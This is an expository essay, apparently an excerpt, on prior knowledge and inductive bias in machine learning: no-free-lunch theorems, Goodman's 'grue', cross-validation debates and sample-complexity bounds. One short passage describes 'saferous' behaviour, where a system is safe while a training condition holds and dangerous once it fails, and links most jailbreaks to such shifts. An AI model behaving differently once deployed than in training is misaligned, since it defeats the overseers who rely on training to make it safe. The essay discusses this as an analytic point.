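# Prior knowledge in learning: why no system learns from scratch, and what follows for AI design

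## What "learning from scratch" means

Learning from scratch means learning with no prior knowledge of the thing to be learned. Philosophers have long called this idea the *tabula rasa*, or blank slate. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces it from Aristotle through Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau to Alan Turing, who in 1950 compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." Artificial neural networks gave the idea a mechanical form. They consist of simple computing units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. An engineer sets the weights at random, runs data through the network and adjusts the weights after each error until the network acquires a useful skill. Because the weights start out random, the skill can seem to come from the data alone.

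According to a well-known argument in learning theory, this conclusion is wrong for networks and for every other learner. Learning well requires prior knowledge, which comes from earlier learning, so no learning algorithm can be general without assumptions about its environment. The argument bears on a practical dispute in AI about how much engineers should build into a system and how much they should leave to training. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "knowledge" and "scratch".

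### Learners and their biases

A learner is any procedure, in a machine or an animal, that turns past data into predictions or actions. Herbert Simon instead defined learning as a change that lets a system do a task better the next time. Scott (1983) objected in *Learning* that a man who puts a new blade in his razor will shave better without having learned anything. Scott preferred to define learning as the organisation of experience, and distinguished the knowledge a system gains that way from the facts and rules of inference that its designer supplies. To say that a system learned from scratch is to claim, at the least, that its designer supplied no such facts or rules.

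Generalisation means being right about cases that were not in the data. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, describes a spam filter that stores every message its user has marked as spam and bins any new message identical to a stored one. This filter is nearly useless, because new spam rarely matches old spam word for word. A filter that picks out the words typical of spam can classify messages it has not seen before, but it can also classify them wrongly, as can any system that draws conclusions beyond its data.

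Asked what number follows 2, 4, 8, most people answer 16, because each number doubles the one before. But the gaps between the numbers are 2 and 4, and if the gaps keep growing by two, the next number is 14. If the three numbers are a repeating cycle, the next is 2. In fact, for any next number there is a rule that produces it. The formula n² − n + 2 + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) gives 2, 4 and 8 for n = 1, 2 and 3 whatever the value of c, because the last term is zero at all three. At n = 4 it gives 14 + 6c, and choosing c suitably makes this any number. All these rules fit the data equally well, so the preference for 16 must come from something other than the data, perhaps schooling or the fact that doubling is quick to describe.

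A hypothesis class is the set of possible answers a learner can give. A learner whose class contains only rules of the form "multiply by a fixed number" must answer 16, while one whose class contains only quadratic formulas must answer 14. Each would be certain of its answer, and more thinking would not let either reach the other's.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one conclusion over another when the data fit both. One kind is a restricted hypothesis class. Another is the order in which a learner tries its hypotheses, if it stops at the first one that fits.

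A prior expresses an inductive bias as probabilities assigned to hypotheses before seeing the data. Suppose a puzzle-solver gives doubling a probability of 0.5, growing gaps 0.2 and the repeating cycle 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over rules that 2, 4, 8 will refute. After seeing the numbers, the solver discards the refuted rules and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, which gives doubling 0.625, growing gaps 0.25 and the cycle 0.125. The odds among the three are still 5 to 2 to 1, so the data eliminated some rules without changing the relative probabilities of the rest.

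### When a bias counts as knowledge

In learning theory, a preference is a bias whether it leads to the right answer or the wrong one, so the word doesn't imply a fault as it does in everyday speech. Prior knowledge is an inductive bias that contains true information about the environment the learner will face.

Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, describe two learners that have to work out which blocks stay put on a table. Both see the same two examples: a small blue cube that stays and a small red sphere that rolls off. The learner that prefers to explain things by size and colour concludes that small blue blocks are stable, while the learner that attends only to shape concludes that cubes are. When shown a small blue sphere, the first predicts that it will stay and the second that it will roll. Only the preference for shape was knowledge,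 because shape determines whether a block stays put, and the learners could not have discovered this from the two examples.

Animals also learn with prior knowledge. Rats that fall ill after eating an unfamiliar food avoid it afterwards. But when the psychologist John Garcia replaced the illness with an electric shock, the rats kept eating the food however often a shock followed it, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recount. The rats' tendency to associate food with sickness and little else is sound prior knowledge in the wild, where food can be poisonous but does not give electric shocks. In Garcia's laboratory, where food did predict a shock, the same tendency kept them from learning the connection.

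B. F. Skinner's pigeons failed in the opposite way. Skinner put hungry birds in a cage where a machine fed them at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and each bird came to repeat whatever it had been doing when the food arrived, such as pecking or turning its head. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe the pigeons as willing to adopt any explanation for the food, and credit the rats' success to prior knowledge the pigeons lacked. But the pigeons had a bias too, because they tied the food to their own movements and ignored the timing that determined its delivery.

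A bias can help a learner even if it is not literally true. *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) compares two learners on data generated by if-then rules. With up to 1,000 examples, naive Bayes was more accurate than a learner that looked for such rules, even though naive Bayes falsely assumed a straight boundary between the classes. When data are scarce, a strong assumption that is roughly right can beat a weak one that is exactly right. We can therefore judge whether a bias carries true information by whether it improves predictions in the environment at hand.

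### Where a bias can sit

Engineers rarely list the assumptions that make up a neural network's bias. These assumptions are spread across the whole design, some in places few people would think to look.

Prior knowledge is most visible in a network's architecture, the pattern in which its units connect. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape is the same wherever it appears. A multilayer perceptron connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, which builds in few assumptions about the input beyond its size. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* that convolutional networks need less data than multilayer perceptrons to learn to classify images. The learning rule,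 the procedure that changes the weights, also introduces bias through its step size, its measure of error and when it stops.

The initial weights can matter as much as either. Bencomo and colleagues cite a case in which a network with meta-learned starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with random starting weights needed about 20,000. In meta-learning, a network learns from many earlier tasks a bias that makes later tasks easier. Bencomo and colleagues used 430 networks of four architectures to test how far meta-learning can make up for differences in design. In one task, a network saw five labelled objects and had to infer a rule such as "blue and large". From random starting weights, accuracy ranged from 64 to 73 percent, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects were shown as pictures or as strings of bits. From meta-learned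 weights, it ranged from 82 to 86 percent, so most of the difference between designs disappeared. Every architecture did badly on tasks far from those used in meta-learning.

Training data from one stage can act as a bias in the next, because they shape the weights with which the learner starts that stage. Bias is by definition something other than the data, but this means the data for the task in question. Whoever chose the earlier data therefore also chose a bias for the later task. Chollet makes a related complaint about AI benchmarks, that experimenters can raise a system's skill at a task through built-in priors or large amounts of training data, and so hide how well the system itself generalises.

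In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, designers also build in prior knowledge through the reward. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) examines the usual recipe for teaching programs to play Atari video games. Designers commonly clip every reward to lie between −1 and 1, which steadies the learning but changes the goal. If every reward in a game is larger than one, the program learns to seek frequent rewards rather than large ones. The recipe also shrinks the screen from 210 × 160 pixels to 84 × 84, drops the colour, stacks four frames together and makes the program repeat each action a fixed number of times.

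Hessel and colleagues replaced these hand-made choices with components that adapt during training. Across 57 Atari games, the adaptive program stayed competitive. On 28 tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies, with no further tuning, it did much better than a comparable program that still used the Atari settings. Those settings encoded knowledge about Atari games that was a hindrance elsewhere, much as the rats' preference was in Garcia's laboratory. Hessel and colleagues add that the effort behind such settings is often hidden, because researchers copy them from earlier work without knowing how much tuning they took.

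### Five senses of "from scratch"

People who say that a system learned from scratch usually mean that its designers removed prior knowledge from one or two of these places. The phrase can mean at least five different things.

In work on neural networks, learning from scratch usually means starting from random weights. Byrnes (2022), in *"Learning from Scratch" in the Brain*, applies this meaning to biology. He hypothesizes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume starts out emitting signals no more useful than chance and becomes useful only through learning within a lifetime. He says this does not make the brain a blank slate, because genes still supply the learning rules, the wiring and settings such as the speed of learning. By this definition, the cortex could contain 50,000 quite different learning algorithms and still learn from scratch.

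"Learning from scratch" can mean learning without examples of how people do the task. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which trained without human games, are famous cases.

"Learning from scratch" can mean training without previously learned knowledge, such as knowledge from earlier tasks. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) uses *tabula rasa* in this sense, though the program still starts with an architecture and a learning algorithm. The paper tested the effect of prior experience on ten Atari games, using a scale on which random play scores 0 and a "teacher" program trained for 400 million frames scores 1. After 10 million frames, a program that started fresh scored about 0.39, while one that could also draw on the teacher's play scored higher than the teacher. Large projects seldom start fresh even in this sense.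 OpenAI spent ten months training a system for the video game Dota 2, and whenever engineers redesigned the network, they transferred the old weights into the new one.

Learning from scratch can mean learning with no built-in structure, where the designer adds nothing specific to the subject being learned. A multilayer perceptron comes close, though someone still chose its size, learning rule and input format.

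"Learning from scratch" can mean learning with *no assumptions at all*, and so with no bias of any kind. Even the proposals with the boldest names assume something. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) describes an agent that learns "from nothing" by reasoning. In its example, a dinner guest works out from a label and some bubbles that his glass holds expensive Champagne. But the guest already knows which countries make sparkling wine and can recognise French, and the paper's definition allows the agent prior knowledge, interests and rules of inference.

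A system can be from scratch in one of these senses and not in another:

| System | Random initial weights | No human examples | No earlier tasks | No built-in structure | No assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained on photographs that people have labelled | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AlphaZero | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Atari program that draws on a teacher program's play | yes | yes | no | no | no |
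| Perceptron with meta-learned weights, trained on computer-generated rules | no | yes | no | nearly | no |

The claim that no system learns from scratch concerns only the last column. So a system that masters a game without human examples is not a counterexample, and neither is a network that starts from random weights.

### The argument

1. Data alone settle no prediction.
2. Learning from a feasible amount of data requires a bias that fits the environment.
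3. Such a bias comes only from earlier learning.
4. So no general learner is free of assumptions.

Premise 1 is the 2, 4, 8 puzzle on a larger scale. Domingos asks the reader to imagine learning a yes-or-no function of 100 yes-or-no variables from a million examples. That leaves about 10³⁰ cases unseen, and without further information, no method of predicting those cases beats flipping a coin. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise by showing that any learner that beats chance on some problems does worse than chance on others.

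The word "feasible" matters in premise 2. A learner that could examine all 2¹⁰⁰ cases would need no bias, but it would have nothing left to predict. Any other learner needs a bias to predict anything, and the bias must fit the problem for it to predict well. Domingos compares induction to a lever that turns a little knowledge into a lot but needs some to start with. Ben-David (2024) puts it more bluntly in a set of lecture slides: "No learning is possible without applying prior knowledge."

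Premise 3 is a claim about origins, and it is the easiest to doubt because a bias might fit by luck. But luck is a poor explanation when only a tiny fraction of possible biases fit, and when an earlier source is usually easy to see. An engineer who picks a convolutional network, or copies someone's Atari settings, is passing on what other people found out. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) observes that people commonly justify a bias by its past successes, and that billions of years of evolution shaped the learning abilities people are born with.

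The conclusion follows without premise 3. If data settle nothing without a bias, then a learner with no assumptions makes no useful predictions, wherever biases come from. Premise 3 adds that somebody or something had to learn the assumptions first. The conclusion also depends on what "general" means. Succeeding in every logically possible environment is much harder than succeeding across the environments that actually occur. A learner that did the second could be very general by ordinary standards while still relying on assumptions about the actual world.

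Premise 3 also risks a regress. If a fitting bias comes only from earlier learning, and that learning needed a fitting bias of its own, the chain has no starting point. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that choosing a bias by looking at past problems is itself a learning problem, so the no-free-lunch reasoning applies to it too, and experience cannot be the root justification of any bias. If they are right, premise 3 has at least one exception, a bias somewhere in the chain that fitted the world but was not learned.

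## Why data alone cannot settle a prediction

The numbers 2, 4, 8 do not determine the next number. Long before computer scientists proved theorems about this problem, philosophers gave reasons to doubt that more numbers would settle it.

In 1748 David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic cannot justify it, because there is no contradiction in a world where the sun has risen every day and fails to rise tomorrow. Experience cannot justify it either, because arguing that nature will stay regular since it always has been already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) relates the no-free-lunch theorems to Hume's point about logic, since the theorems concern what mathematics can prove in advance about a learner.

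Nelson Goodman added a further problem in 1954. Even if past patterns continue, the past contains many patterns, and they imply different futures. Goodman's example was an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if people examine it before some future date and find it green, or if they do not examine it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for the first emerald dug up after the date. The date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to dismiss the word, because someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with the colours swapped) would need a date to define "green".

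Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same idea to AI safety. Suppose engineers train a system on safe responses, and some condition holds throughout training but fails once the system is in use. A response is "saferous" if it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. The training examples then fit saferous behaviour as well as they fit safe behaviour. In their view, most jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules) introduce this kind of change.

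### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar and colleagues also approach the problem by counting functions. Suppose a function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of those inputs. Each of the other n − m inputs could still have any of the k outputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For any unseen input, each possible output occurs in kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions, because the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs can still have any output. The functions that fit the data are therefore split evenly among the possible predictions for that input.

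A learner has to predict the value of a function whose inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. It sees that the function gives 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11, and has to say what it gives at 0. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, or about 288 quintillion. About 15 quintillion of them (19¹⁵) give 0 at 0, and exactly as many give each of the other 18 possible outputs. More observations reduce the total, but the remaining functions are still split equally among the possible outputs at any unseen input. A learner that had seen 18 of the 19 inputs would still have 19 functions left, one for each possible output at the last input.

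A Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior, which gives each of the 19¹⁹ functions the same probability, can remember its observations but cannot generalise from them, even though such a prior may seem neutral. The three observations eliminate every function that disagrees with them and leave the rest equally probable. The probability that the function gives 0 at 0 is therefore still 1/19, as it was before the learner saw any data.

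Trial and error doesn't help either. Suppose a statistician picks one of the fitting functions at random and tests it on two more inputs, say 1 and 2. It passes with probability 1/361, so after a few hundred attempts the statistician will probably find one that passes. But passing at 1 and 2 tells us nothing about the function's value at 0, which is still equally likely to be any of the 19 numbers. Testing hypotheses on fresh data works for scientists because they do not choose their hypotheses at random. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that scientists introduce their bias through this choice, one guess at a time, whereas a Bayesian states it all at the start.

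### Why "simpler" is already a bias

Most people who see a function give 4 at 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11 guess f(x) = x, which gives 0 at 0. The function g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock does at 12, also fits the data, because the added term is zero at those three inputs. It multiplies out to x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which gives 9 at 0.

One might prefer f(x) = x on the grounds that it belongs to a small hypothesis class. Learning theory favours small classes because a rule from a large class can fit the data by accident. But the rival also belongs to a small class, the cubics that begin with x³ − 4x², and this class is exactly the same size as the class of straight lines:

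| Hypothesis class | Size | Members that fit the three observations | Prediction at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 19¹⁹ | 19¹⁶ | every value, equally often |
| Polynomials up to x³ | 130,321 | 19 | every value, once each |
| Straight lines | 361 | 1 | 0 |
| Cubics that begin with x³ − 4x² | 361 | 1 | 9 |

Ebtekar and colleagues rigged the class of cubics by copying the first two terms of the rival function after seeing the data. Even so, a learner that started with this class would predict well if the true function were the cubic and badly if it were f(x) = x. The reverse is true of a learner that started with straight lines. Nothing in the three observations favours straight lines, so the feeling that they are the honest choice comes from the reader.

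A preference for simple formulas is not a neutral rule either. A function that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, giving 0 for the inputs 0 to 9 and 10 for the inputs 10 to 19, yet a learner that favours low powers of x predicts it badly. What counts as simple also depends on the language of description, as it does with "green" and "grue". In a notation that had a single symbol for the cubic, f(x) = x would be the longer expression. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language, because one can design a code that gives the shortest names to whatever the prior favours. Solomonoff induction, which measures simplicity by the length of a computer program, still depends on the choice of programming language.

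### Mitchell's case for bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the case for bias in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), which gave machine learning its standard definition of the word. He considered a learner that has to sort things into two classes and has no preferences among the possible sortings. Its hypothesis class contains every possible sorting, and it rejects a sorting only when an example contradicts it.

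Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of a learner that tastes oatmeal and rules out no possibility in advance. A bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to divide the eight kinds into tasty and not tasty. After the learner has tasted six kinds, four ways remain, because each of the two untasted kinds could be tasty or not. Each untasted kind is tasty in two of the four and not tasty in the other two, so the learner can classify only the six kinds it has already tasted.

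Mitchell concluded that a learner's ability to go beyond its examples comes from its biases, so programmers should state those biases openly and justify them rather than try to remove them. Mitchell suggested justifications such as facts about the subject, how the result will be used, and analogies with earlier learned generalisations.

### The theorems of Wolpert and Schaffer

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved a result that also applies to biased learners. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with someone who gets oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from earlier mornings, whether today's will be tasty. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories. There are 128 possible strategies, since a strategy has to give a prediction for each of the seven situations the person might face.

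Each of these strategies predicts all three mornings correctly in exactly one history, gets one morning wrong in three histories, two wrong in three, and all three wrong in one. This is because a strategy and a list of its right and wrong guesses together determine the history. For example, if the strategy predicts "tasty" and the guess is wrong, the oatmeal was not tasty that morning. There are eight possible lists and eight histories, so each list occurs in exactly one history. This holds whether the strategy predicts more of the same, predicts a reversal, or predicts "tasty" every day. Averaged over the eight histories, every strategy is wrong half the time.

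Wolpert and Schaffer extended this to learning from labelled examples, including cases where the link between an item and its label is partly random. They measured a learner's error only on items that were not among its examples, so memorizing the examples doesn't help. Averaged evenly over all the ways the world could attach labels to items, this error is 1/2 for every learner, however many examples it has seen, as long as some items remain unseen. Schaffer called the result a conservation law, since a learner can gain accuracy in some worlds only by losing it in others. Wolpert credits the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler.

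The result depends on how one scores mistakes. If learners predict a number and the score is the squared distance from the truth, always guessing the middle of the range does better on average than always guessing the top. This advantage comes from hedging, not from the data.

### A version without an average

A theorem in the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David concerns failure on a single learning problem, rather than average performance over worlds. Suppose a learner has to answer yes or no about the items in some domain, and the number of labelled examples it sees is less than half the number of items. For every such learner, there is a problem that some rule solves perfectly, but on which the learner has at least a 1/7 probability, over the draw of the examples, of choosing a rule with an error of at least 1/8.

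The proof uses only 2m items, which can be labelled yes or no in 2²ᵐ ways. Treat each labelling as a possible world in which every example is equally likely to be any of the 2m items. Any m examples leave at least half of the items unseen. For each unseen item, the worlds can be paired so that the two in a pair differ only in that item's label. The learner gets the same data in both, so it gives the same answer about the item, which is right in one world and wrong in the other. Across all the worlds, the learner is therefore wrong about each unseen item exactly half the time. Since at least half of the items are unseen, its average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so its expected error must be 1/4 or more in at least one world.

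The last step turns this expected error into a probability. Let p be the chance that the learner's error in that world is above 1/8. The error is then at most 1 with probability p and at most 1/8 otherwise, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which can reach 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) contains the whole proof in a form that a computer can check, and also covers infinite domains, where every finite sample counts as less than half.

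The figures of 1/8 for the error and 1/7 for its probability are low because the proof uses a domain only twice the size of the sample. With 100 times as many items as examples, the same pairing argument gives an average error of at least 0.495. In Domingos's case, with a million examples and 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, the average is practically 1/2.

The proof also assumes that every item is equally likely, whereas in real data some items turn up more often than others. In *Overfitting has a limitation*, Suzuki and Wang (2025) adapted the theorem to uneven distributions and found that the amount of data a learner needs grows with the exponential of the Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This exponential is N for N equally likely cases and much smaller for data concentrated on a few cases. Concentrated data reduce the amount a learner needs because a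 modest sample already contains most of what will come up again.

### The objection to averaging over all worlds

Wolpert summed up the theorems by saying that all learning algorithms are equivalent, on average. Critics soon objected to this average because weighting all possible worlds equally assumes that the labels of unseen items have nothing to do with the labels of seen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount a 1995 analysis in which Rao and colleagues called this a universe "in which learning is impossible". All learners do equally well in such a universe, but we can infer little from this about learners in ours.

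The philosopher Gerhard Schurz showed that a uniform prior, which gives the same probability to every infinite sequence of yes and no, is far from neutral. Someone who holds this prior is certain from the start that no computer program could generate the actual sequence, and so rules out patterns in advance.

One of Wolpert's two replies was that dropping the uniform average does not favour any learner, because for every weighting of worlds that suits one algorithm there is another that suits its rival. Averaged over all weightings, the algorithms perform equally well again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this has the same problem as the uniform average, since nobody has given a reason to treat all the weightings equally either.

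The other reply concerned the burden of proof. Wolpert held that anyone who uses an algorithm has to show that it suits the world's actual weighting. Several critics accepted this and argued that our world has strong regularities. Wolpert had already given that as the reason some algorithms do better in practice. But the evidence for these regularities comes from past experience, so the argument returns to Hume's circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics conceded too much. They argue that Wolpert has to explain what the probabilities of whole worlds mean and why they should be equal, because he introduced them. Ordinary learning theory assumes only that some unknown process generates the examples, without saying how probable each such process is.

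The objection refutes the claim that all learners are equivalent, but a weaker claim still holds. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it, for every learning algorithm that takes only data, there is a situation in which it performs badly and another such algorithm performs well. No such algorithm is therefore universal. The textbook theorem is one instance. Its proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad case exists, which requires no assumption about how likely that case is.

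The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave another example in 1963, with a proof that doesn't use averages. For any computer program that predicts the next item in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence in which each item is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program is wrong every time, but some other program can generate the sequence and therefore predict it perfectly.

Some prediction methods are still strictly better than others, though none is best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot in which, for any prediction method, some other method succeeds in all the same situations and in further ones.

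Whether data can settle a prediction also depends on which functions are possible. If every function on the numbers 0 to 18 had to be a straight line, observations at any two of those numbers would determine the values at all the others, and a learner that drew the line through them would never fail. But the data would be enough only because of the restriction to straight lines, which someone would have to supply.

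### Data-only and model-dependent learners

The claim that no universal learner exists concerns procedures that turn data directly into conclusions, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call data-only algorithms. They argue that many standard methods are instead model-dependent, meaning that they need both data and a model. The model is a hypothesis class or a prior that the user chooses for the problem.

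The most common example is empirical risk minimisation, which picks from a given hypothesis class the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. With the three earlier observations, it predicts 0 at x = 0 if the class is straight lines and 9 if the class is cubics that begin with x³ − 4x². Without a class it makes no prediction. Similarly, Bayesian learning needs a prior before its rule for updating probabilities gives an answer. Once the user has supplied a model, the method and model together form a data-only learner, and the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it. But the bias comes from the user's choice of model, and the method itself can work with many models.

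Empirical risk minimisation will work in some applications and fail in others, depending on the class of rules it is given, so it should be judged by how well it uses that class. Learning theory guarantees that, on average, its error exceeds that of the best rule in a finite class by at most √(ln N / 2n), where N is the number of rules in the class and n the number of examples. This holds whatever process generates the examples, provided that they are independent draws from it.

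A method that relies on past accuracy depends on the assumption that the examples so far are not misleading, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. They argue that this assumption is part of the statement of the problem, so every method for solving the problem shares it.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that although every inference from experience needs some assumption, Hume was wrong to conclude that all such inferences need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A doctor who generalises from a drug trial and a geologist who generalises from a drill core rely on different assumptions. If Sober is right, a learner can be useful without any assumption about the universe as a whole, as long as it has a suitable one for its task.

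### Cross-validation and its opposite

The sharpest dispute over the No Free Lunch theorems concerns cross-validation, the usual way to choose among several learning algorithms. Cross-validation sets part of the data aside, trains each algorithm on the rest and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the part set aside, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that makes the most. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists who choose from the same list of favourite algorithms, one by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation. Each scientist is in effect a learning algorithm, so by the theorems the two perform equally well on average over all possible worlds.

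Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that cross-validation comes with a guarantee. A simple form of it trains the candidates on half of the data and picks the one that does best on the other half. The expected error of that candidate is at most √(ln c / n) above that of the best candidate, where c is the number of candidates and n the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the difference is at most about 1.5 percentage points for 10 candidates and 2.6 for 1,000. By the same mathematics, anti-cross-validation ends up close to the worst candidate. Calling the two methods equally justified therefore implies that there is no reason to prefer the best candidate to the worst.

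Both results are correct, and a small example shows how they are compatible. Suppose there are 100 bowls of oatmeal, a learner tastes ten, and the only candidate rules are "all the bowls are tasty" and "none of them is". Cross-validation picks the rule that fits most of the ten, and anti-cross-validation picks the other. If 90 of the 100 bowls are tasty, the sample will typically contain about nine tasty ones. Cross-validation then predicts about 81 of the other 90 bowls correctly, and anti-cross-validation about 9.

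Now suppose that exactly 50 bowls are tasty and the sample happens to contain seven of them. Only 43 of the remaining 90 are tasty, so cross-validation is correct on 43 and anti-cross-validation on 47. In an evenly mixed world, a sample with many tasty bowls leaves fewer among the rest, so betting against the sample works slightly better. Evenly mixed worlds are also far more common. There are about 10²⁹ ways to make 50 of the 100 bowls tasty, but only about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to make 90 tasty. If we weight every way equally, the many narrow wins for anti-cross-validation cancel the far fewer big wins for cross-validation.

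Wolpert acknowledges that no scientist would use anti-cross-validation and that it is difficult to construct cases where it wins. He suggests that cross-validation might eventually be justified by the size of its wins. There could be worlds where it wins by a certain margin and none where it loses by as much. The theorems don't rule this out, because they compare only averages.

Wolpert presents the uniform average as a mathematical tool and denies ever advocating it as a belief about the world. On this reading, the central result is a formula for how well an algorithm does. The formula multiplies the algorithm's performance in each possible world by the probability of that world and adds up the results, so the score is high when the algorithm does well in the probable worlds. Pointing out that the real world is not uniform therefore doesn't defend an algorithm, since the world could be uneven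 in a way that favours a different algorithm. Wolpert asks what assumption about the world cross-validation depends on, and observes that nobody has managed to write it down, though almost every scientist relies on it.

Wolpert also disagrees that guarantees like Sterkenburg and Grünwald's settle the matter. For each possible world, these guarantees describe how a method would do across all the samples it might have received there. But a scientist has a single sample and does not know which world it came from. To draw a conclusion about unseen cases from the guarantee and that sample, the scientist needs probabilities for the worlds.

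Much of the disagreement is about where to put the assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald put it in the list of candidate algorithms. If a user has good reason to think that one of the algorithms on the list suits the problem, the same reason supports using cross-validation to find it. Wolpert holds that the assumption has to be a statement about which worlds are probable. On either account the data do not supply the assumption, which is all premise 1 requires.

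Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that their approach does not justify the choice of model. Any defence of the model leads to the regress that threatened premise 3, and soon to Hume's problem in its general form, which goes beyond machine learning. They also see a difficulty with deep neural networks, where method and model are hard to separate, so there may be no clearly stated model to defend.

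## How prior knowledge cuts the number of examples needed

An assumption that fits the problem reduces the number of examples a learner needs, and learning theory can estimate by how much. The estimate matters for premise 2, which holds that learning from a feasible amount of data requires such an assumption. If a learner without assumptions needed only ten times as many examples as one with a suitable assumption, engineers could make up for the missing knowledge by collecting more data.

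### Counting the examples

Suppose a learner must tell edible mushrooms from inedible ones by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether a mushroom has gills or a ring. The features allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 descriptions. The learner has a hypothesis class that contains the true rule, sees a random sample of labelled mushrooms and picks any rule in the class that agrees with all of them. The goal is at least a 95 percent chance of picking a rule that misclassifies at most 10 percent of mushrooms.

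Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of mushrooms. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So if the class contains |H| rules, the probability that any bad rule agrees with all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). To keep this below a chosen level δ, it is enough that

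m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

In the mushroom problem, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Suppose the learner knows that the rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold, such as "has gills and has no ring". A conjunction can require a feature, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. The logarithm of this number is only 22, so the formula gives about 250 examples. If the rule could be anything, the class must contain every way of sorting the 1,048,576 descriptions into edible and inedible. The formula then gives about 7.3 million examples, about seven times the number of descriptions.

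| What the learner knows about the rule | Rules in the class | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| It depends on a single feature | 40 | 67 |
| It is a conjunction of at most three conditions | 9,921 | 122 |
| It is a conjunction | 3.5 billion | 250 |
| Nothing | 2^1,048,576 | 7.3 million |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the size of the class, halving the class saves a fixed number of examples, about seven in this problem. Even a class of billions of rules therefore doesn't need many examples. The class of all rules needs far more, because one would have to halve it more than a million times to reduce it to the size of the class of conjunctions.

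The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, so the learner might manage with fewer. Without assumptions, a learner can only memorise the labels it has seen and guess the rest. If every description is equally common, about 1.7 million random examples will leave a fifth of the descriptions unseen, and guessing their labels produces an error of 10 percent. The learner therefore needs about a quarter of the examples the formula gives, but still thousands of times the 250 for conjunctions.

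A better algorithm would not remove this difference. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 20 for the conjunctions and 1,048,576 for the class of all rules. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that the lowest error any algorithm can guarantee after n examples is proportional to the VC dimension divided by n. This guarantee covers the worst distribution of examples, and they note that learning in practice can be much faster.

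Neural networks also need many examples when they lack prior knowledge. Baxter (1994) pointed out in *Learning Internal Representations* that even a single unit that classifies images of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 weights to set. A learner with no knowledge of the problems it will meet needs a very large hypothesis class, and therefore an extremely large training set. At the other extreme, Baxter imagined recoding each image as "yes" if it shows a handwritten 1 and "no" otherwise. A learner could then recognise the digit after seeing one example, but the recoding would be useless for learning any other character.

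Knowledge saves examples only if the true rule is in the class, or close to a rule that is. The size of the class does not show whether this holds, as the rigged class of cubics illustrated. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about the VC dimension, which does not change if someone reverses every conjunction's answer for the same arbitrary set of mushrooms. A learner can usually detect a badly wrong class, because none of its rules will fit the examples, but this does not show which class to try next.

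### The price in bits

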